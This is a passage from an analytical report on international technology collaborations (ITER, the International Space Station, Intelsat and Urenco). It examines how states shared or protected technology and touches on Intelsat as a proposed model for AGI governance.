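Some delays had causes other than the division of work. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, a Turkish newspaper report of October 2026, describes cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which protects the cold magnets from heat. The cracks came from a combination of stress from bending and welding the pipes and chlorine left over from silver-plating. A single supplier could have made the same mistake. Workers have also spent three years correcting the edges of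 the vessel sectors so that the sectors can be welded together, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. That problem is easier to connect with the division of work between Europe and South Korea, but a single manufacturer might also have had trouble with such large pieces.

### Cost and schedule

When the parties signed the ITER agreement in November 2006, they expected construction to take ten years and cost 5 billion euros, with operation beginning in 2016 (CORDIS, *ITER parties sign agreement*). By 2014, according to McCray, the official estimate was about 13 billion euros, and figures derived from an American government estimate came close to 50 billion dollars, which he thought extremely high. A single price is hard to calculate because members contribute in kind, each paying its own firms at its own prices. The official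 figure assumed that Europe would manufacture everything.

Poor management contributed to the delays, and a 2015 assessment almost ended the project. Irfan (2015), in *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on*, reported projected costs of more than 20 billion dollars. The project then got a new director-general and a revised schedule, which also slipped.

Under the current schedule, set in 2024, research begins in 2034, the magnets reach full energy in 2036, and deuterium-tritium operation starts four years later than in the 2016 plan. Sözcü puts the extra cost of the latest delay at about 5 billion euros. Construction has since gone better. In July 2026, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor core almost six months ahead of schedule. They installed the seventh in late November,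 according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two should follow by the middle of 2027.

ITER's members have cooperated for a long time, but not easily. The agreement was signed 21 years after the Geneva summit, and the first experiments are expected 28 years after the signing. The distant benefits may have contributed to these delays, because governments can tolerate more delay when they don't expect to need a machine soon.

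### Who may use the knowledge

The text of the treaty, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), is more protective of property than CERN's Convention. ITER must publish its scientific results, but only after a reasonable time in which the owners can obtain patents or other protection. The rules for inventions depend on where they came from and how other members want to use them:

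| What a member owns | Other members' public fusion research | Other members' commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions it makes for ITER | Free licence | It must offer a licence on terms as good as it gives anyone else, and may charge |
| Existing inventions needed for ITER, except trade secrets | Free licence | It must make its best efforts to offer a licence or the component |
| Existing trade secrets needed for ITER | It must make its best efforts to sell a licence or the component | It must make its best efforts to offer a licence or the component |

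The organisation may use the trade secrets to build, run and repair the machine, but must keep them confidential. A member can therefore supply a magnet without teaching its rivals everything it knows about making magnets, and some components are close to black boxes. ITER's statement that members receive all the project's intellectual property is broadly true of new inventions, but doesn't cover the expertise firms already had.

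These rules also show that the negotiators were already preparing for a commercial market in 2006. They agreed in advance who could sell what, rather than relying on fusion power being far off. Agreeing was probably easier while nobody knew whose inventions would be valuable.

The agreement also requires members to use material, equipment and technology from ITER only for peaceful purposes, and forbids them to transfer any of it to anyone else for use in nuclear weapons. But no member has to hand over technology if its own export-control laws forbid it. CERN's Convention has a similar exception for security.

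The treaty also makes it hard for members to leave, as the United States did in 1998. No member could withdraw during the first ten years, and Europe, as the host, can't withdraw at all. A member that leaves must still pay its share of the construction cost.

### What changed when investors arrived

Fusion looks closer to the market now than it did in 2006, at least to investors and some governments. The magazine Monocle reported in 2025 that a growing number of entrepreneurs blame ITER's slow progress more than the difficulty of fusion itself. Technology companies that need electricity for data centres have also become interested in fusion.

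In November 2026 France published a ten-year fusion strategy, which aims to have the technologies for a European pilot plant ready by 2035. World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026) reports that the strategy relies on ITER, the French tokamak WEST and the Laser Mégajoule, which uses inertial confinement. The research minister, Philippe Baptiste, said that France strongly supported ITER but also wanted to develop national equipment. The target date is four years before ITER plans to use deuterium and tritium, so France does not intend to wait for ITER's most important results. That date is also less than ten years away, so fusion nearly meets this report's definition of near-term, although a pilot plant is not yet a profitable product.

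Most of the evidence from ITER itself suggests that its members have not started withdrawing people, parts or knowledge. We might expect them to have done so if low stakes had been holding the project together. All seven still belong to ITER, and the last sector of the vacuum vessel arrived in October 2026. The European team that made it used lessons from South Korea's work on the other sectors, so members are sharing at least some manufacturing knowledge. US ITER's *US hardware contributions to ITER*, an undated official page, lists twelve systems that the United States is supplying and describes the work as more than 54 per cent complete.

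Russia has remained a member of ITER through the war in Ukraine. This is weak evidence of goodwill, since ITER's director-general told Monocle that the project had no mechanism for expelling a member. Sanctions have added paperwork and delayed shipments, but they were a response to the war, not to competition over fusion.

Private companies can also get some of ITER's knowledge. Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* describes open-source software, public reports and handbooks, and plans for catalogues of suppliers and expertise. For more specific help, a company should have an ITER member nominate it and must respect the technology owner's rights. Member governments can therefore share ITER's knowledge with their own industries while keeping some control over which firms receive it, but a start-up from a country outside ITER would have no obvious sponsor.

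Rising commercial interest has so far led members to build up national programmes alongside ITER more than to break it up. But this is a weak test of the low-stakes explanation, because the members made their main commitments when fusion power seemed further away. They have already paid for and delivered much of the machine, and wouldn't get their money back by leaving now. Governments could also be more guarded in their national programmes than at ITER, where the treaty obliges them to share.

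DEMO would be a harder test of cooperation because it would be much closer to something companies could sell. In 2005 Europe and Japan still saw building it with other countries as possible, but they promised only to cooperate on its location if that happened. Now France is preparing for a European pilot plant. If ITER's members build separate plants, commercial rivalry may be one reason. Another may be that a government can afford a pilot plant without six partners, particularly if private investors pay for part of it.

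## Why did the United States and Russia build a space station together?

The International Space Station is probably the best-known counterexample to the low-stakes explanation. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries built it, and crews have lived on it continuously since November 2000. Like ELDO, the failed European rocket project, it involved technology with military uses. Its two main partners, the United States and Russia, had also spent four decades preparing for nuclear war with each other. If states could cooperate only on technology without military uses, the project should have failed.

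### The invitation of 1984

The partnership began without Russia in January 1984, when President Reagan announced that the United States would build a permanently occupied space station and invited friendly countries to take part.

*Together in Orbit* (Logsdon 1998), a history published by NASA, describes how strongly some American officials opposed foreign partners. In 1982 NASA hired eight American firms to study possible uses for a station. Some needed export licences to exchange information with European firms. The Defense Department blocked the licences, even though the Europeans were allies and NASA insisted that the work involved no sensitive technology. NASA therefore played down the idea of foreign partners while it sought Reagan's approval for the station. The model it prepared for a White House meeting in December 1983 had no foreign parts. A few senior officials added the invitation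 to foreign partners a week before Reagan's speech, without formally assessing the risks.

NASA had already seen a partner learn from a joint project and then compete with the United States. In the early 1970s, European governments had hoped to develop parts of the Space Shuttle, or a vehicle to move satellites from the Shuttle into higher orbits. NASA found European industry was five to ten years behind and feared the United States would lose more than it gained from joint development. The Defense Department didn't want foreigners involved with a vehicle that would carry secret satellites. Europe was left with Spacelab, a laboratory that fitted inside the Shuttle's cargo bay. Even so, Europeans learned from Spacelab how to manage complex space projects, and they soon applied this to Ariane, a rocket that competed with American launchers.

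Commercial rivalry was also a reason to invite partners. James Beggs, the head of NASA, argued in 1983 that other countries would then spend their money on cooperating with the United States instead of competing with it. A European observer warned that a large contribution to the American station would leave Europe unable to afford an independent one. The partners had commercial reasons to join, too. Japan accepted the invitation partly to acquire advanced technology, and Canada wanted to build on its success with the Shuttle's robotic arm.

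### The dispute over military use

In 1983 the Defense Department concluded that it had no need for the station. But three years later, while NASA was negotiating with its partners, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Use Space Station for 'Star Wars'* reported that the department might want to use the station for research on Reagan's planned defense against ballistic missiles. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, then wrote that the United States must be prepared to "go forward alone" if its partners barred military activities or insisted on an equal say, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). At the time, Europe planned to spend $2 billion on the station and Japan $1 billion.

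The partners objected less to military research than to American control over it. Even Japan, which was the most sensitive about military activity in space, had indicated it might accept a small amount. But an American draft from early 1987 would have let the United States use every part of the station for national security. It would also have let the United States veto what its partners did in their own modules, without giving them the same right.

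The agreement that the partners signed in September 1988 let each of them decide whether a proposed use of its own module was peaceful. In separate letters, the United States stated that the agreement gave it the right to use its modules for national security, and its partners accepted this. NASA kept the right to decide when the partners could not reach a consensus. Canada could not stop the Pentagon from using Canadian robotic equipment, so it negotiated a right to have NASA buy it out if they could not settle a disagreement.

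Military stakes thus made the agreement harder to reach, as the low-stakes explanation predicts. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria, all neutral countries, dropped out before the signing, although they gave financial reasons. But the other governments reached an agreement without giving up military use. They divided the station into national sections, so that no government had to approve what another did in its own section.

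### Why Russia joined

Shortly before the 1988 signing, Reagan cited the Soviet Union's space stations as a reason to build an American one. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American officials worried more about unemployed Russian engineers and about Russian firms selling missile technology abroad.

One sale raised all these worries. In 1991 Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Soviet space industry, agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make them. India wanted the engines, which burn extremely cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, to launch heavy satellites. The United States objected that the sale broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which governments restrict exports of missile technology, and imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos.

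The United States also offered Russia access to the commercial launch market and a place in the space station if it complied with the regime, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. In July 1993 Russia agreed to follow the regime's rules and to sell India finished engines without the technology. Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with the United States would bring in about 600 million dollars, compared with 350 million from India (India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993)).

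On 2 September 1993, the United States and Russia announced that they would build a space station together. They signed a memorandum on missile exports the same day, and a senior American official ranked it as the most important of that day's agreements. In December, the existing station partners formally invited Russia to join, and Russia accepted.

The first stage was a series of up to ten Shuttle flights to Mir, the Russian station, where American astronauts would spend 24 months in total. AIP reports that the United States agreed to pay Russia 100 million dollars a year for four years. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a 1995 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts NASA's total purchases from Russia at nearly 650 million dollars for the fiscal years 1994 to 1997. The office expected the money to keep Russian engineers employed, so that fewer would take their skills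 abroad, and to help keep Russia within the missile regime. A government worried about relative gains would not normally pay a recent enemy's rocket industry, and some American observers questioned the policy, but the United States paid because it was more worried about other buyers.

The partnership had practical motives as well as security ones. The station was late and over budget, and in June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station* describes the joint plan as a way to lower the cost and speed up construction. Russia also had the most experience of keeping people in orbit for long periods. A year after the close vote, with Russia in the partnership, the House voted by a wide margin to keep the station. By then Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which had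 much less military significance and no comparable diplomatic purpose. The two projects differed in other ways, but the station's connection with a high-stakes problem probably helped it to survive.

### Did the payments stop missile sales?

Some Indians doubted that the United States was worried about missiles. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article, points out that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. Liquid hydrogen boils away unless it is kept very cold, so it is a poor fuel for a weapon that must be ready to launch at short notice. Koptev also told the Russian hearing that cancelling the deal would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States in the launch market. The American objection may therefore have been partly commercial. But American officials also wanted Russia to follow export rules in general,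 whatever the military value of one engine.

India received seven finished engines. Indian scientists claimed to have obtained drawings as well, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. The Indian government planned to test its own version by the end of 1998, but did not fly one successfully until 2014. This suggests that withholding the technology delayed India by years, though the original plan may have been too optimistic.

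The effect on Russia's other exports is less clear. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* lists Russian help with an Indian submarine-launched missile from the mid-1990s. In 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station because it believed that Russian organisations were helping Iran with missiles. So there is good evidence that the United States brought Russia into the station partly to limit the spread of missile technology, but much weaker evidence that this worked.

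### How the partners protected their technology

The partners signed a new agreement in January 1998 to include Russia. The agreement, a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), gives the United States the lead in overall management, but each partner designs, builds, owns and controls its own modules.

This division follows a rule NASA had used for years, called a clean interface. Two partners agree on how their modules will connect, including the shape of the joint and the supply of power and data, but neither has to explain how it built its module. In 1982 Kenneth Pedersen, NASA's director of international affairs, recommended separate pieces of hardware with as few connections as possible, specifically to limit the transfer of technology. Engineers were already planning the station as a group of modules instead of one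 large structure, which helped.

The agreement also limits what partners must share with each other. Under JAXA's *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, a partner has to hand over technical data only if both sides consider it necessary for the project. It never has to break its own laws to share data, so national export controls still apply. CERN's Convention and the ITER agreement contain similar exceptions.

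Partners compensate each other mainly through barter. A partner that supplies power or other services to the station receives a fixed share of the laboratories' time, which it can trade or sell. Europe built two connecting modules for NASA in exchange for the Shuttle launch of its own laboratory. Barter lets each government spend its money at home, as in-kind contributions do at ITER. It also reduces direct dealings between firms in different countries, which NASA considered the most likely way for technology to leak.

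NASA paid Russia in cash, and a Russian company built the first module, Zarya, for the United States. The other partners had no substitute ready for some Russian parts, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1995 that this created unprecedented risks for the programme. Zvezda, the Russian module with the first living quarters, reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late. After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA depended on Russian rockets to carry its astronauts until 2020, under a black-box arrangement in which it bought only seats.

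### Why China is not a partner

China never joined the station, although it would have had access to the same laboratory on similar terms. Under the 1998 agreement, a non-partner can use one of the laboratories only if every partner consents, so the United States could keep China out by refusing.

American worries about China concerned rockets and satellites more than the station. In 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives accused American satellite companies that had investigated failed Chinese launches of passing on knowledge that could help China improve its missiles. In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without specific approval. Representative Frank Wolf, for whom it is named, was concerned about espionage and China's human rights record. Congress has repeatedly renewed the restriction.

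Concern about missiles was one reason the United States accepted Russia as a partner but not China. Russia already had missiles comparable to America's and two decades of experience with space stations, so it had less to learn from a partnership than China, which did not put its first astronaut into orbit until 2003. The United States also hoped that Russia's membership would provide work for its many unemployed rocket engineers. China had a growing space programme and no comparable surplus of engineers.

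China built its own station, Tiangong, despite being excluded from the International Space Station. It launched the first module in 2021 and has kept crews aboard continuously since 2022. China had planned a station since the early 1990s, so we can't say exclusion caused it to build one, but it did have to develop the technology without American help.

### The partnership during the war in Ukraine

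Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did not end the partnership. That July, Russia announced that it would leave after 2024, but the same month NASA and the Russian space agency Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment. In 2023 Russia confirmed that it would stay until 2028. By then, the other partners had committed to staying until 2030.

Low stakes are a poor explanation for why the partners kept running the station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The European Space Agency suspended its work with Russia on a Mars rover that March and later ended it, although a rover looking for signs of life has even less military value than a space station. The better explanation is that the partners could not easily separate the station. It relied mainly on Russian engines to stay in orbit, while American solar panels supplied much of the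 electricity for the Russian section. Europe could delay its rover and find other suppliers, but neither side could quickly replace the other's part of an occupied station.

### The station and the technology around it

A defender of the low-stakes explanation can reply that the station was never very valuable in war or business. The Defense Department saw no need for it in 1983, and later it mainly wanted to keep its options open. Japan hoped that companies would make new materials and medicines in weightlessness, but this was only a hope. On this view, the station is a laboratory like CERN, only in orbit, and it fits the explanation.

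This reply is right about the station but leaves out the technology that the partners needed to build and reach it. The shared object is what members build and use together. The surrounding technology is what they need in order to do so and could also use elsewhere. The stakes of the two can be very different:

| Part of the project | Military or commercial stake | What partners shared |
|---|---|---|
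| The laboratory in orbit | Low | Agreed shares of its use |
| The modules | Moderate, because firms gain skills they can use elsewhere | Finished hardware and the data needed to connect and run it |
| The rockets | High, because of missiles and the launch market | Transport, but not the designs |

The partners shared most where the stakes were lowest. They did not share the knowledge of how to build the rockets, and the 1993 bargain with Russia restricted the spread of such knowledge. The station is therefore consistent with the claim that low stakes are necessary for cooperation.

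But the station does refute a broader claim that people often draw from CERN and ITER, that rivals can't run a major project together in a high-stakes field. They can if they find something they are willing to share and can keep it separate enough from the technology they want to protect. The low stakes of what they share don't explain who gets to take part, either. Russia and China would have shared the same laboratory, but the United States treated them differently because of its relations with each country and the technology around the laboratory.

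The separation also has limits. Spacelab was a finished laboratory with a clearly defined interface, but Europe still gained management skills from the project that it used to build a competing rocket. The United States could tolerate this because the competitor was an ally and the skills were only a small part of what a rocket programme needs.

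## How did states share satellite communications and uranium enrichment?

The partners in the space station shared a laboratory but not their rocket designs. Two other projects from the Cold War are harder to reconcile with the low-stakes explanation, because what the members shared was valuable in itself. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, which led to the company Urenco. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the proportion of atoms that split most easily, and they can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

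### Why the United States wanted partners

President Kennedy announced plans for a worldwide satellite system in May 1961, in the same speech that committed the United States to landing on the Moon. Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) gives three reasons for the plan. The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, so a satellite system offered a quick success. It also wanted to reach developing countries, to spread American influence and keep them from becoming communist. Finally, it wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system first.

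AT&T handled almost all overseas telephone calls from the United States. It planned to use medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive antennas to track them. Such a system would have been much better suited to the busy routes between America and Europe than to poor countries. In 1962 Congress created a separate private company, Comsat, to set up a global system with other countries. Telephone companies and the public each held half the shares, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors.

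Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any foreign government had signed an agreement. The United States could therefore have built the satellites alone. But an international call by satellite also needed a ground station at the other end, and foreign governments would have to build those stations or let Americans build them. The United States also needed other countries' agreement to reserve radio frequencies, in an international body where every state had one vote.

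Each new member also made the system more useful to the others. The 19 countries that negotiated the first agreement formed 171 pairs that could call each other, and a hundred countries would form 4,950, although most pairs would make few calls. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* describes satellites as "facilities ideally suited for joint use by many States".

This explains why the United States needed customers and cooperation abroad, but not why it gave other countries a share of ownership. AT&T had long negotiated directly with foreign governments, and Comsat could have sold them satellite service in the same way. Partners would pay 39 per cent of the expected cost, but Comsat had already raised the whole sum. The better explanation is political, since a system that Americans imposed on the world would have had little propaganda value. European governments had little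 influence on this decision. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they didn't have the technology.

### Ownership, votes and Comsat

The founders signed interim agreements in August 1964. The main one, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), gave members joint ownership of the satellites and the equipment that controlled them. Each member's quota set its payments, ownership share and votes. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of telephone traffic. Counting long domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, raised the American quota.

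| Founding members | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61 |
| Fifteen European states | 30.5 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 |

On routine matters a simple majority was enough, so the United States could outvote everyone else. Fourteen more important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European support. But if members disagreed for 60 days, the requirement for some of these matters fell from 12.5 to 8.5, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but couldn't block them if the United States and the other three countries agreed.

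New members reduced the existing members' quotas, but the newcomers' combined quotas could not exceed 17 per cent, which kept the American share just above half. (Forethought gives the original American share as 60.1 per cent, but that would eventually have fallen below half.) In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The agreement also made Comsat, the American company that owned the largest share of the system, its manager. Comsat designed, bought and operated the satellites under the general direction of the members' committee. The other members accepted this partly because the terms were temporary. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by the beginning of 1969, and everyone expected Europe's bargaining position to improve by then as the American lead shrank, which would probably leave the United States with less control.

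Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into service over the Atlantic in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered the world. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Comsat and Intelsat*, nearly a hundred nations were using it by the mid-1970s, including Israel and Egypt, and India and Pakistan. Enemies could share the network easily because they didn't have to tell each other anything about how a satellite worked.

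### European complaints about contracts

Intelsat had a weaker rule than fair return. The manager had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and spread contracts among members according to their quotas only when bids were about equally good. American firms had started earlier and could draw on NASA's research, so they won nearly all the early contracts. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) reports that firms outside the United States received none of the spending on the first generation of satellites, 3 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. Their share of the fourth was between 28 and 37 per cent.

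In 1972 the United States was providing 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital, and Intelsat was spending 92 per cent of its money there. Dividing share of spending by share of capital, as European space officials did, gives a return coefficient of about 1.8 for the United States and an average of about 0.17 for everyone else. Spain and Denmark had threatened to leave Europe's space research organisation, ESRO, with coefficients twice that average. Yet countries kept joining Intelsat, probably because they also received telephone and television links and a return on their investment. A commercial stake can thus keep countries in a project if they benefit as users, even when their firms get very little of the work.

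Members also had free access to the inventions and technical information the project produced, which should have helped foreign firms catch up. Their share of the contracts did rise with the fourth generation, but only after years of complaints, and partly because Europeans were also building satellites outside Intelsat.

### Symphonie and the right to compete

The interim agreements aimed to create a single global system, and the United States used its control of rockets to protect that system. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a directive that barred American help for foreign communications satellites outside Intelsat.

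This conflicted with the American government's aim of having Europe spend its money and engineers on civilian rockets instead of nuclear missiles, which gave it reasons to help the European rocket organisation, ELDO. *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (Rostow, 1966) set out an offer of assistance under the existing rules on communications satellites and missiles. The United States still had a reason to hold back some rocket technology because of its commercial interest in Intelsat.

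In June 1967 France and West Germany agreed to merge their plans for communications satellites into a project called Symphonie. The CIA thought the two countries wanted to improve Europe's position in aerospace, win more contracts from Intelsat and gain influence over how the world organised satellite communications. France also hoped to serve French-speaking Africa. The two governments split the costs and contracts equally, and builders had to rearrange the work several times to keep the split equal. By 1970 the expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million.

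In 1968 the project's directors asked NASA to launch two of the satellites. NASA offered to do so for a fee if the satellites remained experimental. Since France was already considering commercial use, the directors took this as a refusal to launch anything that might compete with Intelsat. NASA objected only to commercial use, although the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes NASA's reply simply as a rejection.

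Meanwhile, the members renegotiated Intelsat. France led the demand for a right to set up regional systems, while the United States wanted to keep the single global one. The permanent agreement of 1971 allowed members to create separate systems that were technically compatible with Intelsat and did not cause it significant economic harm. Intelsat's judgement on whether a system met these conditions was not formally binding. The agreement came into force in February 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). It limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system, and required Comsat to give up management of Intelsat by 1979. Each government received one vote in a new assembly.

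The right to build a competing satellite was of little use without a way to launch it. In October 1970 the United States promised to launch a European satellite unless Intelsat decided against it. The Europeans thought this meant that two-thirds of members would have to vote against the launch to block it. In February 1971, under pressure from Comsat and American manufacturers, the United States said that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. If all 77 members voted, Europe would have needed 26 votes under the first rule and 52 under the second.

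### How much did Symphonie contribute to Ariane?

ELDO's rocket, which was supposed to launch Symphonie, failed in November 1971, and ELDO's members cancelled it in April 1973. France and West Germany then needed another rocket for their satellites, so they approached both superpowers. The Soviet Union said it could not launch before 1976. In June 1974 France and West Germany reached an agreement with the United States that kept Symphonie experimental and required the two countries to follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever used it commercially. NASA launched the two satellites in 1974 and 1975.

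European governments had approved the Ariane rocket in July 1973, when Symphonie still had no launcher. In Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, Hubert Curien, who led both the French and the European space agencies, says Symphonie helped bring about the decision, because Ariane would end Europe's dependence on others to launch its satellites. The article is Airbus' history of its own satellite, so it may exaggerate Symphonie's importance.

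Symphonie was probably one of several causes. France had long wanted an independent rocket and was willing to pay most of the cost. In October 1972, President Nixon also announced a more restrictive policy on launches for other countries. Symphonie was the best evidence for the French side in the dispute over whether Europe could rely on American rockets, because it showed that a supplier could offer a launch and still control what its customer did with the satellite.

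The American restrictions eventually helped to create a competitor. A September 2026 recollection in Via Satellite, a trade magazine, describes how Ariane's supporters won an order from Intelsat in the late 1970s, which made it more credible to set up a company to sell launches. By the 1990s Ariane had most of the commercial launch market. Restricting access can protect a lead for some years, but it also gives partners a reason to pay for an alternative.

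### Intersputnik and privatisation

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, which was open to any member of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, but it proposed its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1968 and set it up in 1971. Intersputnik remained small. Soviet satellites were less advanced, and Moscow had less need of an international network because most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic. Since the Soviet Union stayed out, Intelsat was not really a case of cooperation between the main Cold War rivals, although some hostile neighbours did use it together.

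Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted just over a decade. Regional systems took some of its traffic, the United States allowed American firms to compete with it from 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Once competitors could offer cheap international calls, rich countries had less need for an organisation owned by governments and national telephone companies. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the political reason for it.

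American law then pushed Intelsat towards privatisation. According to the US Senate report on one bill, the bill withheld direct access to the American market, the most lucrative in the world, until Intelsat became a private company, which it did in 2001. This fits the economic argument that a profitable technology does not need a joint project if companies will pay for it. But by then the joint project had lasted 37 years and had built the network when no other country could.

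### Does Intelsat prove that states can share a strategic technology?

Hadshar and MacAskill call Intelsat a "proof of concept" for a joint project on a technology with great commercial and strategic importance. They see it as a possible model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. They argue that the United States had a large lead, chose to share anyway, and got what it wanted. Intelsat covered the world within five years, its Soviet rival stayed small, and many developing countries joined. In their view, the United States chose a joint project because satellites were strategically important, so the high stakes helped cause the cooperation.

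They are right about that, which is a serious problem for the view that high stakes always favour working alone. But the kind of value matters as well as the amount, because sharing increases some kinds and reduces others. Suppose a satellite network is worth 10 to the United States alone and 30 in total with its partners. If the United States receives 61 per cent of the total, it gets 18.3 and is better off sharing. Now suppose another technology is worth 30 to a sole owner but only 24 in total once partners have it, as in the earlier example of a race. The same 61 per cent is worth 14.6, so a leader confident of winning would rather keep the technology to itself.

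A state that leads in a communications network has reason to share it, because each new member makes the network more valuable. The same state may have reason to withhold a secret weapon or a cheaper manufacturing process, even when the stakes are equally high, because these can lose value with each additional owner. Intelsat is therefore good evidence about technologies that need foreign users, but weaker evidence about technologies that are valuable mainly because they keep their owner ahead.

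The most sensitive military technology also stayed outside Intelsat. Armed forces built separate satellites for secret communications, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from these military programs. The United States did not share its rocket designs either. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge these limits and expect the military applications of AGI to be more important than those of communications satellites.

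Still, Intelsat's members owned the part of the technology that earned the money, and they received the technical information the project produced. Intelsat therefore shows that states can share something with high commercial stakes. Urenco is the better test of whether they can do so when the military stakes are also high.

### Why three governments pooled their centrifuges

In the late 1960s Western European governments expected to build many nuclear power stations, most of which would need enriched uranium. The United States was the main Western supplier. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each made progress with centrifuges. On 4 March 1970 they agreed at Almelo, in the Netherlands, to combine their efforts.

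Their treaty, the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), gives several reasons for this. The governments wanted a substantial European supply of enriched uranium and a joint research programme that could compete with other suppliers. They also hoped to strengthen cooperation within Europe. Britain was trying to join the European Community, and the treaty provided for a review if it joined.

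The military stake was at least as obvious as the commercial one. Britain already had nuclear weapons, while West Germany and the Netherlands did not. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force one day after the signing at Almelo. A joint project let Britain and the Netherlands see what West Germany was doing with centrifuges, and gave each of the three a say in what the others exported. The danger of the technology may therefore have been another reason to develop it together.

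Britain resisted a joint fusion programme at CERN in 1958, but in 1970 it agreed to share centrifuge technology, which was much closer to both weapons and commercial use. The main difference was that Britain had believed it was ahead in fusion, whereas all three Urenco partners had something to contribute on centrifuges. Britain also had only two partners in Urenco, while the CERN plan would have involved Euratom and eleven other states.

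### How the governments kept control

The partners set up two companies. A British minister told Parliament that one would own and run the enrichment plants from a headquarters in Britain, and the other would design and build them from a headquarters in Germany (Hansard (1969)). The first plants would be at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands. Each country had a right to an equal share in the companies, and each would host a plant or a headquarters.

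A Joint Committee of the three governments supervised the companies. Each government had one vote and every decision had to be unanimous, so any of them could veto the export of a centrifuge, the transfer of information to another country or the choice of a site for a large plant. The committee could also give the companies binding instructions. At CERN, by contrast, two-thirds of the members can approve a budget. The veto could delay decisions, but it also let each government prevent its partners from selling a dangerous technology against its wishes.

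Several rules dealt with the kind of cheating that can ruin a joint project:

- No government could use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, or help anyone else to do so.
- A government that wanted to start new commercial research on centrifuges first had to offer it to the joint companies, which had four months to accept.
- If the companies declined and the government went ahead, it had to offer them the results as well before it could use them.
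- Governments could use information they received from their partners only for the joint work, unless the partners agreed otherwise.

These rules made it harder to use the joint results in a secret national programme and finish first. They also made the partners dependent on the companies, so the companies had to do their best to fill any member's orders. If an order required a new plant, the companies had to fill it as long as the member covered any shortfall in funding.

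The governments also promised that nothing from the collaboration would help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and that the companies would not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Inspectors would check both promises. All three governments had to follow a common system for classifying and protecting secrets. Keeping their secrets together let Urenco's members avoid the kind of race for secret knowledge that CERN's members avoid by publishing everything.

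Urenco is the strongest evidence against the claim that low stakes are necessary for cooperation. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany shared how the centrifuge works, the part of the technology that made the stakes high. Britain probably had little to fear from Dutch or West German centrifuges because the three countries were allies. If so, the relationship between the partners can matter more than the stakes of the technology.

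### A. Q. Khan and the cost of leakage

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge programme. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they helped the government enrich uranium and build nuclear weapons. He later led a network that sold centrifuge technology to countries including Iran, Libya and North Korea. Bannink, of the Dutch nuclear documentation centre Laka, covers the network at length in a 2020 report on Urenco.

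The theft happened despite a treaty with detailed secrecy rules, and it required only one employee of one subcontractor, not a dishonest government. The number of member states is therefore a poor measure of the risk. Suppose 100 people have access to sensitive designs, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them in any year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent in a year and 63 per cent in ten years, whether the people work for one country or three.

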